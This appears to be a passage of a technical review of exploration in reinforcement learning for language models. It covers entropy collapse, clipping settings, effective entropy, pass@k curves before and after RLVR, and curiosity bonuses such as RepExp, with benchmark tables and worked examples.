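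These results count against the idea that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy. Park and colleagues note that in another team's earlier experiments, random rewards clearly improved the scores of Qwen models but did little or nothing for Llama and Olmo models. When Park and colleagues ran their own tests, entropy fell in all three families, so a model can lose entropy without scoring higher.

Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with real rewards, three times under each of three settings. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

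| Clipping | Average accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper clipping limit left average accuracy almost unchanged but raised the chance of solving a problem at least once. Entropy still fell, because real rewards also lower it by discouraging wrong answers, but it fell less. Across 15 combinations of clipping limits on a smaller model, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Entropy may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well a model does with many attempts, at least when runs differ only in clipping.

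### Attempts to keep entropy up

The traditional way to prevent entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, but Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other settings. A penalty for drifting from the original model also stabilised entropy but made accuracy worse.

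Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, give a possible reason. Most of the texts a model could write in response to a problem are wrong, so a reward for spreading out probability mainly favours wrong answers. They calculated the ideal policy for a reward of 1 or 0 plus a bonus for the entropy of whole answers. If there are S possible correct answers and N possible wrong ones, and the bonus has weight w, the ideal policy is wrong with probability

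N / (N + S × e^(1/w))

With 1,000 correct answers and a billion wrong ones, a weight of 0.05 gives an error rate of 0.2%, and a weight of 0.1 gives 98%. Real training never reaches this ideal, and practical bonuses use token entropy, so these weights don't carry over to Cui and colleagues' experiment. But the calculation shows how a small change in the weight could make a harmless bonus cause mostly wrong answers.

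Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens with very high covariance, using two methods. Clip-Cov randomly picks some of these tokens, 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalises the model for changing the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance, which are the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one. When entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov.

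On average over seven benchmarks, KL-Cov beat GRPO by 2.0 percentage points with the smaller model and 6.4 with the larger. The table shows some of the larger model's scores.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 35.6% | 22.3% | 77.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 84.6% |

The large gains on the AIME competitions suggest that the ceiling of b − a applies to training without entropy control and isn't a fixed property of the model. Keeping some entropy seems to have helped, but Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the level at which they held entropy and the model's performance, so they could not say how much was best.

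These methods do not always prevent a breakdown. When Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model had begun to write until it ran out of space, and the share of answers with a properly marked final result fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every rollout then failed, so the model had too few successes to recover. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of many training runs, also reports that Clip-Cov slows some collapses without preventing them. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy only fluctuated, while some runs with low entropy were productive. The account recommends checking entropy alongside scores on held-out problems.

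### Near-zero entropy with good accuracy

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the same 8,000 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. The methods' order by entropy did not match their order by accuracy. The clearest example was GTPO, a variant of GRPO. Its entropy fell close to zero early in training, but it still reached 61.0% on MATH500 with the smaller model and 71.0% with the larger, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO.

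To find out what the models had lost, the team sorted the models' correct answers by solution method and calculated an effective number of methods. A model that uses three methods equally often has an effective number of 3. If it uses one of them 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the number is about 1.5, even though it can still use all three. The table shows how much of the base model's effective number the 7-billion-parameter model kept after training.

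| Training method | Accuracy on MATH500 | Variety of methods retained |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 85.9% |

Every training method reduced variety, but by less than the word "collapse" suggests, and even GTPO kept 85.9% of it. GTPO's near-zero entropy still did some harm, since the method retained the least variety at both model sizes and had the lowest pass@64. Single-attempt accuracy barely reflected the loss of variety. DAPO had the highest accuracy in the table despite retaining slightly less variety than GRPO.

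Entropy may fall partly because the model makes fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong answers than in correct ones for all 12 trained models. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear for all but the two GTPO models. If wrong answers have an average token entropy of 0.5 and correct ones 0.2, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.41 to 0.26, even if neither kind of answer becomes less varied.

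Yu and colleagues ran each training method only once per model size, on a single model family, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The broader finding is more reliable, because a model with almost no token entropy scored about as well as models with much more.

### Counting only correct answers

Fu and colleagues propose a different measure, effective entropy, which leaves out wrong answers:

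effective entropy = −Σ p × ln p, over correct answers only

Here p is the probability of a whole answer. They also built a training method, VEPO, that adds this quantity to GRPO's objective. VEPO gives every correct rollout extra reinforcement, which is stronger the less probable the answer was. Wrong answers get none, however improbable they are.

The experiments compared VEPO with GRPO and with an ordinary entropy bonus on two models that had already learned to reason from R1's answers. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

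| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Ordinary entropy bonus | VEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.4% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 59.2% | 61.1% |

VEPO beat GRPO with each of three random seeds at both sizes. Fu and colleagues also tried a version that reinforced all correct answers by the same extra amount, and it scored 49.2% and 59.9%. So more than a third of VEPO's improvement came from reinforcing correct answers more strongly, rather than from favoring improbable ones.

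One of their comparisons shows that token entropy can be misleading. With a method that gives less weight to updates on improbable tokens, token entropy rose sharply late in training while accuracy levelled off or declined. The method's effective entropy was lower than that of the ordinary entropy bonus, which suggests that the extra variety was mostly in wrong answers.

Effective entropy rises with accuracy as well as variety, so a less varied model can score higher if it is more accurate. For example, a model that is right half the time, with an entropy of 100 among its correct answers, would have an effective entropy of about 50. A model that is right 90% of the time, with an entropy of only 60 among its correct answers, would have an effective entropy of about 54.

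Fu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they separately compared how many methods each model used. They took the 441 MATH500 problems on which the models trained with GRPO and VEPO had both produced at least eight correct answers, drew eight correct answers per problem from each model, and used software to group them by method. The GRPO model used an average of 2.31 methods per problem, and the VEPO model used 2.68. Higher accuracy can't explain the difference, because the comparison used the same number of correct answers from each model. But it covers only problems that both models could already solve repeatedly, so it doesn't show whether VEPO helps a model find a first solution to a harder problem.

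### Three models with equal entropy

Three models could each have eight equally likely answers to the same problem, all of the same length. The first gives one correct answer and makes seven different mistakes. The second is always right and uses one method in eight wordings. The third is always right and uses eight different methods. All three have the same token entropy and the same entropy over whole answers.

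| What the model varies | Accuracy | Entropy of answers | Effective entropy | Correct methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its errors | 12.5% | 2.08 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Its wording | 100% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1 |
| Its methods | 100% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 8 |

Ordinary entropy is the same for all three models. Effective entropy separates the model that varies its errors from the other two, but it does not distinguish a new wording from a new method. Only the count of methods identifies the model that can solve the problem in several ways.

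We can't tell from these numbers which model is exploring usefully. The two models that are always right can't learn anything more from this problem. The model that varies its errors can, because about 66% of its groups of 8 rollouts would contain a correct answer to reinforce. A range of methods is useful on other problems where the usual method fails but another works.

The measures are least informative on problems the model has never solved. If every answer is wrong, effective entropy and the count of correct methods are both zero, whether the model has tried eight approaches or repeated one mistake. Ordinary entropy may be high in both cases, since a model can word the same mistake in many ways. To tell whether a model is exploring such a problem, researchers would also have to compare the methods in its wrong answers.

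## Whether training without a bonus narrows or widens what a model can solve

Training with GRPO usually makes a model more accurate and its answers less varied. If the model loses some of its methods, it may stop solving problems it used to solve occasionally. But if it gets better at each step of a solution, it may start solving problems that were once too hard for it. To find out which effect is larger, researchers give models many attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. They call it sharpening when training only raises the probability of answers the base model already gives.

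### Pass@k curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school-level and competition problems. The reward depended only on the answer. Both versions of each model got the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

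The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, but after training it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

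| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts. Extra attempts don't help the trained model, because it almost always solves A within two or three tries and can no longer solve B at all.

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each solved 25 problems on which their own success rate was below 5%. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

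Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the trained models' answers were under the base models, and found that the base models could already produce them. They conclude that RLVR makes a model sample good answers more efficiently but adds no new reasoning, so the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

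The crossing curves show that the trained models lost more problems than they gained at high k. Some problems may still have become solvable for the first time, because the average can fall even when that happens.

### Three meanings of "beyond the base model"

Whether a trained model goes beyond its base model depends on what "beyond" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least three ways.

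*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is almost never a solution that a base model has zero probability of writing. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so every finite answer has some probability. Training therefore can't take a model beyond its base model in the sense of producing answers that the base model could never write. However, test settings can create real zeros. Yue and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability, so an answer that needed a token outside that group could not appear, no matter how many attempts the model made.

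**Practical sampling reach.** The base model may give a solution so little probability that nobody would sample enough answers to see it. Whether a solution is out of reach in this sense depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails all 8 attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 31%. The limit falls to 1.2% after 256 straight failures and to 0.3% after 1,024.

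**A new combination of old steps.** The base model may be able to produce every step of a solution but rarely combine them. If a solution needs six steps and the model has a 10% chance of producing each one when it is needed, it will write the whole solution once in a million attempts on average. To test for new combinations, researchers have to examine the steps as well as the final answers.

The crossing curves test practical reach. So do most of the replies to Yue and colleagues, although they use very different numbers of attempts.

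### Overtraining on problems the model already solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary RLVR does teach models to solve new problems, but that pass@256 falls anyway because most of the training goes to problems where it cannot rise. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the marginal value of raising p is the rate at which pass@k rises with it:

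k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For 256 attempts, this value falls extremely fast:

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@256 | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23% | 198 |
| 1% | 92% | 20 |
| 5% | almost 100% | 0.0005 |
| 12.5% | almost 100% | 0.0000000000004 |

If 1 of 8 rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%. At that rate, pass@256 is within about one part in 10^15 of its maximum, so further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256. The training still shifts probability from rarer answers to the ones the model samples most.

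One success in 8 rollouts may be luck. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt succeeds at least once in 8 attempts about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 could still rise. Chen and colleagues allow for this by treating all values of p, the chance of success per attempt, as equally likely before sampling. On that assumption, problems with no success in 8 rollouts account for 97% of the total marginal value. If a training set had many very hard problems, there would be more to gain after a single success than this calculation implies.

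They tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, which they trained for 20 epochs, or complete passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of problems with at least 7 correct rollouts out of 8 grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average results on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, changed as follows:

| | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
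|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

So the last three quarters of the training gained 0.4 percentage points with one attempt and lost 4.6 with 256.

The team then trained only on problems with no correct rollout. Standard GRPO gets no signal from such problems, so Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and kept that signal even when all 8 answers were wrong. This made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and it fell further as the number of successes increased.

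This is a little like a curiosity bonus, since it pushes the model away from answers it has already tried. But the model avoids those answers because they were wrong, and a new answer gets no extra reward for being new.

Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, mostly in the early epochs, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The gains are evidence that training can make some problems solvable in a practical number of attempts, but not that the base model could never have solved them, since its success rate on some may have been close to 1%.

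The paper's method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by its estimated marginal value and skips those with almost none. The table compares pass@256 for BBG, the base model, and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
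| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG also raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 percentage points over the base model. On three of the four benchmarks, though, it mainly prevented losses. The clear increase is on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so a gain of 10 percentage points means three more problems solved. All of these experiments used one training set and models of about the same size.

Two other papers describe a similar trade-off. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning hard problems can widen what a model solves but makes it forget some easier ones. The forgetting hides the gain in subjects where the model has trained heavily, but pass@k can rise in less familiar subjects. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR helps when the model's most common answer to a problem is correct, and does harm when the model sometimes finds the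 correct answer but more often gives a wrong one. Making many attempts is most useful on this second kind of problem.

### Solutions lost at the first step

A fall in pass@256 could mean that the model can no longer carry out some solutions, or that it no longer starts them. Zhou and Li (*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, 2026) distinguished between these explanations using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the player can reach 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A computer can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model was missing.

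In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles at several points in training.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training first widened what the model could solve and then narrowed it. Much of the early widening probably came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid form. The final model failed 33 puzzles that the model had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. In 320 attempts per puzzle, it solved none that the step-50 model had missed.

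Zhou and Li found that the final model could still complete solutions it had almost stopped starting on its own. They grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and the first operation, then gave the model an opening and let it continue. The final model completed a solution with the chosen opening 21.2% of the time when given that opening, compared with 1.8% when it was not. For 28 openings, the model had found solutions at step 50 but none in 320 attempts at step 275. Given those openings, the final model succeeded 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier model (47.5%).

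The probabilities also changed mostly before the first operation. Across a set of valid solutions, the average probability of a token before the first operation fell by a factor of about 90 during training, compared with a factor of only 1.3 for tokens after it.

So a lower pass@k doesn't prove that the model has lost a skill. It also shows a weakness of passive exploration. Once an opening becomes rare, the model seldom samples it, so training can seldom reward it again. Asking the trained model for a different method raised the share of valid solutions it found from 11.1% to only 12.5%. Mixing the weights of some later layers with their values from step 50 raised the share to 15.2% without lowering accuracy.

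The same thing happened with ordinary mathematics problems. In one GSM8K question about baking cookies, a 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, it never did so in 64 attempts. In these problems, hundreds of tokens can follow the first calculation, so the model has more chances to make a mistake later. Still, when Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that the trained model no longer chose, it reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500.

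RLVR does not always narrow what a model can solve. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned first from written solutions, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through RLVR. RLVR raised its pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while its first calculations remained nearly as varied as before. OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show which part of its training preserved the variety.

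### Finishing, reliability and reach

Most benchmark results are for one attempt, where trained models clearly do better than their base models. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, asked how much of that improvement comes from new knowledge. The study compared 20 released models, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, with the models from which their training had started. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. Yang tested each pair on physics and mathematics problems, with a limit on the number of tokens, and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

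- Finishing is the change from completing more or fewer answers before the tokens run out.
- Reliability is the change in how often a finished answer is right.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all 8 attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

Leaving reach aside, accuracy is the share of answers that a model finishes multiplied by its reliability, the share of finished answers that are right. Suppose training raises the share finished from 60% to 90% and reliability from 80% to 85%. Accuracy then rises from 48% to 76.5%. Under Yang's formula, finishing more answers accounts for 25.5 percentage points of the gain (0.30 × 0.85) and higher reliability for 3 (0.60 × 0.05).

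The table shows the average gains in physics, at the token limit used in each model's training.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose base models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 whose base models usually finished | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

Reach averaged 0.3 percentage points across the 20 models, and no model gained more than 2.1 points of reach on any of the four problem sets.

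Yang also examined 144 cases in which the trained model solved a physics problem and the base model failed all 8 attempts. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 43% chance of failing all 8. Yang gave the base models 56 more attempts at 121 of the problems, and they solved 87. Among the 34 left unsolved, the difference disappeared in 22 when Yang sampled both models again, and in 9 the models' answers differed only in form, which left 3 real gains. Yang found 2 more by reading the answers to the 23 problems that didn't get extra attempts, so only 5 of the 144 apparent new solutions (3.5%) were real.

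New solutions may be more common than this suggests, because reach excludes any problem on which the base model left even one of its 8 answers unfinished. Problems that the base model never got right but sometimes left unfinished account for a tenth to a third of the total gain. Even with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of those that the trained models got right. Counting them as reach would make little difference for most models but would raise ProRL v2's figure to 6.7 points.

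Yang's test is about practical reach, but part of the study looked at individual steps. A language model identified the step that made a trained model's answer right where the base model's answer was wrong, and the base model's other attempts were then searched for that step. In one set of 26 such steps, the base model had written every one, though it often failed to get from the step to a correct answer. These trained models had therefore become more reliable at using steps the base model could already write.

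### Longer training and help from a teacher

Short training runs might miss solutions that take a long time to find. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Their approach, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), has no curiosity bonus. To keep the model's answers varied, they used a high temperature of 1.2, loosened the upper clipping limit and penalised drift from a reference copy of the model. They periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the penalty would not limit the model's progress.

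"ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models" reported average gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model had put its answers in the wrong tags. The scores were averages over single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

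Wu and colleagues tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL had raised accuracy on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the models with and without ProRL training both solved every problem. The table shows the number of problems across all their benchmarks.

| Version | Solved by both models | Only after training | Only before training |
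|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |

Some of these differences must be due to chance, since one model sampled twice would not solve exactly the same problems, but chance alone would not favour the original model so consistently. In three kinds of puzzle, ProRL v1 was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, so longer training seems to have widened what the model can solve in a few areas and narrowed it in a larger number.

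*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, but its models had help from a teacher's written solutions. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training problem and picked 20 problems near the limits of what the model could do: 10 that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it never solved. The model learned from the teacher's solutions to these problems, then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeated the whole process three times.

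Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, training with a teacher raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the level before training, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher-trained models could solve more problems in a practical number of attempts, but the gain did not come from random sampling alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extends what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained one base model in two ways on the same mathematics problems. With 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning on written solutions scored 66.9% on Minerva and RLVR scored 55.2%, although RLVR scored higher on a single attempt.

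### New steps in an artificial grammar

Nobody can be sure which methods appeared in a released language model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on a language they invented. The language has 20 symbols and rules for rewriting each symbol as a short string. If b can become dff, for example, the model can also contract dff to b. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of these single steps.

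For reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to one symbol within 256 tokens. It received a reward of 1 for ending on the right symbol in the right format, whether or not the steps in between followed the rules. Level 1 problems can be solved in single steps within the limit, and each later level needs one more step than the one before. The model trained only on levels 1 to 3.

The table shows how many of 16 test problems per level the pretrained model solved with 1,024 attempts.

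| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After training with GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts by learning compressed steps that were not in its pretraining text. Some merged a sequence of steps. For example, if the rules allow ae to become c, and bc to become a, the model can turn bae directly into a. Others carried out two separate contractions at once. GRPO first made the model better at single steps. Merged steps became more common later and eventually overtook single ones.

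Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its correct rollouts. The fine-tuned model tried many unusual steps, but most of them broke the rules, and its progress soon levelled off. The model trained with GRPO broke the rules far less and found more valid shortcuts. The researchers concluded that trying more unusual steps, as a curious agent might, was not what made the difference.

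The two methods treat invalid steps differently. Suppose 4 of 8 rollouts are correct, and an invalid step appears in 1 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning imitates the whole correct rollout, including its invalid step, and never sees the three failures. GRPO gives the correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the step receives a total of −2 and becomes less likely. In general, GRPO favours a step when

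share of correct rollouts containing it > share of wrong rollouts containing it

Abdulsalam and colleagues credit selection rather than more exploration, because random sampling produced enough unusual steps to learn from and the comparison with failures identified the useful ones.

However, the shortcuts depended on the pretraining text. Valid ones appeared earlier and more often when the text contained long runs of contractions. They developed much less when the researchers broke up the runs but kept the number of contractions about the same. The model had to learn to carry out several steps in a row before reinforcement learning could merge them.

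The model passed this experiment's tests of both practical reach and new combinations of old steps, but the token limit makes the result less dramatic. The pretrained model may have failed levels 4 and 5 because its single-step solutions did not fit within the limit, and with more tokens it might have solved some of the same problems. Under Yang's definitions, an improvement on problems where the base model runs out of tokens does not count as reach, but the merged steps were new regardless of the limit.

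Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. At four levels where the problems were too long for this method, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts after GRPO training, whereas the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid merged step. The model also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X (Y exclusive-or Y is always false). It applied this rule correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits, although no training problem had shown or required it.

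### Combining separate skills

A model can also combine skills it learned separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with invented functions that transform strings of letters. A model that can apply f and g separately may still fail to apply one to the result of the other. They report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows, and they count this as a new skill. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that after reinforcement learning, a model playing Countdown could handle more numbers than it had seen in training and arrange its calculations in new ways, although some arrangements remained difficult.

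Other experiments found much less transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising separate skills was often not enough for tasks that combined them, although practising the combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

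*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a reason for the disagreement. Its models learned to solve small algebra problems and then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains in models that had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Models that had seen only single problems did not improve, even though they could solve each part of a chain.

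Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that the string experiment began with a large pretrained model, which had probably already seen many examples of combining operations, whether or not the researchers supplied any. Pretraining may have given the model a small chance of combining the functions correctly, and reinforcement learning could then have built on its occasional successes.

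## Novelty bonuses tested on language models

Passive exploration seldom brings back an approach that the model has almost stopped sampling. A curiosity bonus could do so by rewarding the model for answers it rarely gives. Starting in 2025, several teams took the classic bonuses designed for game-playing agents and adapted them to language models.

### What counts as a curiosity bonus

A curiosity bonus rewards a particular answer for being novel. Entropy bonuses, looser clipping and pass@k objectives encourage variety in other ways.

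An entropy bonus depends on how widely the model spreads its probabilities before it picks a token, so it is the same whichever token the model picks. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a bonus for surprise, which is −ln p, where p is the probability of the token picked. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33, while the surprise is 0.11 for the first token and 2.30 for the second.

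A looser clipping limit, such as clip-higher, helps rare tokens only when they appear in correct answers, so it does not reinforce a new approach that fails.

A pass@k objective rewards a group of answers if at least one is correct. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an implicit way to encourage exploration, since the model can vary its answers when it is uncertain. But eight different wrong answers still get no reward, just like eight copies of the same wrong answer.

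### Novelty in the model's own hidden states

Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty using the language model's own hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token and its context. Their method, RepExp, averages the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens in an answer into a single point, h. In a comparison on selecting answers, this average was more than twice as efficient as the hidden state of the last or second-to-last token alone. RepExp then compresses h to between 32 and 512 dimensions and subtracts the average point for answers to the same prompt.

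The novelty of an answer is

bonus = h′S⁻¹h, where S = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼ′ over earlier answers

Here h′ is h written as a row, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a regularization constant that keeps S invertible when there are few earlier answers. S records how much the earlier answers cover each direction, and its inverse gives less weight to the directions they cover well.

Suppose there are two dimensions, λ is 1, and the one earlier answer is at (1, 0). Then S is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so its inverse is diagonal with entries 1/2 and 1. An answer at (x, y) therefore scores x²/2 + y².

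| New answer | Bonus after 1 earlier answer at (1, 0) | Bonus after 9 earlier answers at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a repeat | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0.71, 0.71), a mixture | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| (0, 1), a new direction | 1 | 1 |

The bonus for a repeated answer shrinks as 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier copies, much like a bonus based on visit counts. Unlike a simple count, it gives a partial bonus to an answer that partly resembles earlier ones. Researchers call this an elliptical bonus because answers with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse.

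Tuyls and colleagues first used the bonus without training, to choose which answers to check. The model generated thousands of answers per question, usually 6,400. RepExp picked one at random, then repeatedly picked the answer with the highest bonus given those already chosen. This method simplifies the idea behind SpannerSampling. RepExp usually found a correct answer in fewer checks than random selection did. For a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, this efficiency improved by more than 50% on four of the five benchmarks.

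The largest gain was on protein sequences, where RepExp needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random selection. These checks were scores from structure-prediction software, not laboratory tests. Like SpannerSampling, RepExp reduces only the amount of checking.

RepExp depends on good representations. It made selection worse for some weak models, such as one with 0.5 billion parameters, but helped the strongest models on almost every task. It also did not help when answers were sampled at a high temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel but are no more likely to be correct.

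### Training with RepExp

For training, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the GRPO reward:

total reward = 1 or 0 for correctness + 0.01 × bonus

In this version, S includes every rollout in the group, including the one being scored, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. S keeps nothing from earlier batches, so novelty means differing from the other seven rollouts, and a mistake from an earlier batch can count as novel again.

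The experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three random seeds per method. RepExp matched GRPO's pass@256 with between 19 and 80 attempts across AIME 2024, MATH and GSM8K, and needed 80 on AIME 2024. With many attempts, GRPO did worse than the starting model, while RepExp matched or beat the starting model. With few attempts, RepExp still improved on the starting model but was slightly less accurate than the model trained without the bonus.

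They also compared RepExp with an "unlikeliness" reward, which gives more credit to correct answers that have low probability under the current model. RepExp was slightly worse on AIME 2024 with fewer than 64 attempts and better with more. The AIME result is less certain than the others because the team used the same 30 problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to test. On MATH, each training step took about 37% longer with RepExp than with GRPO.

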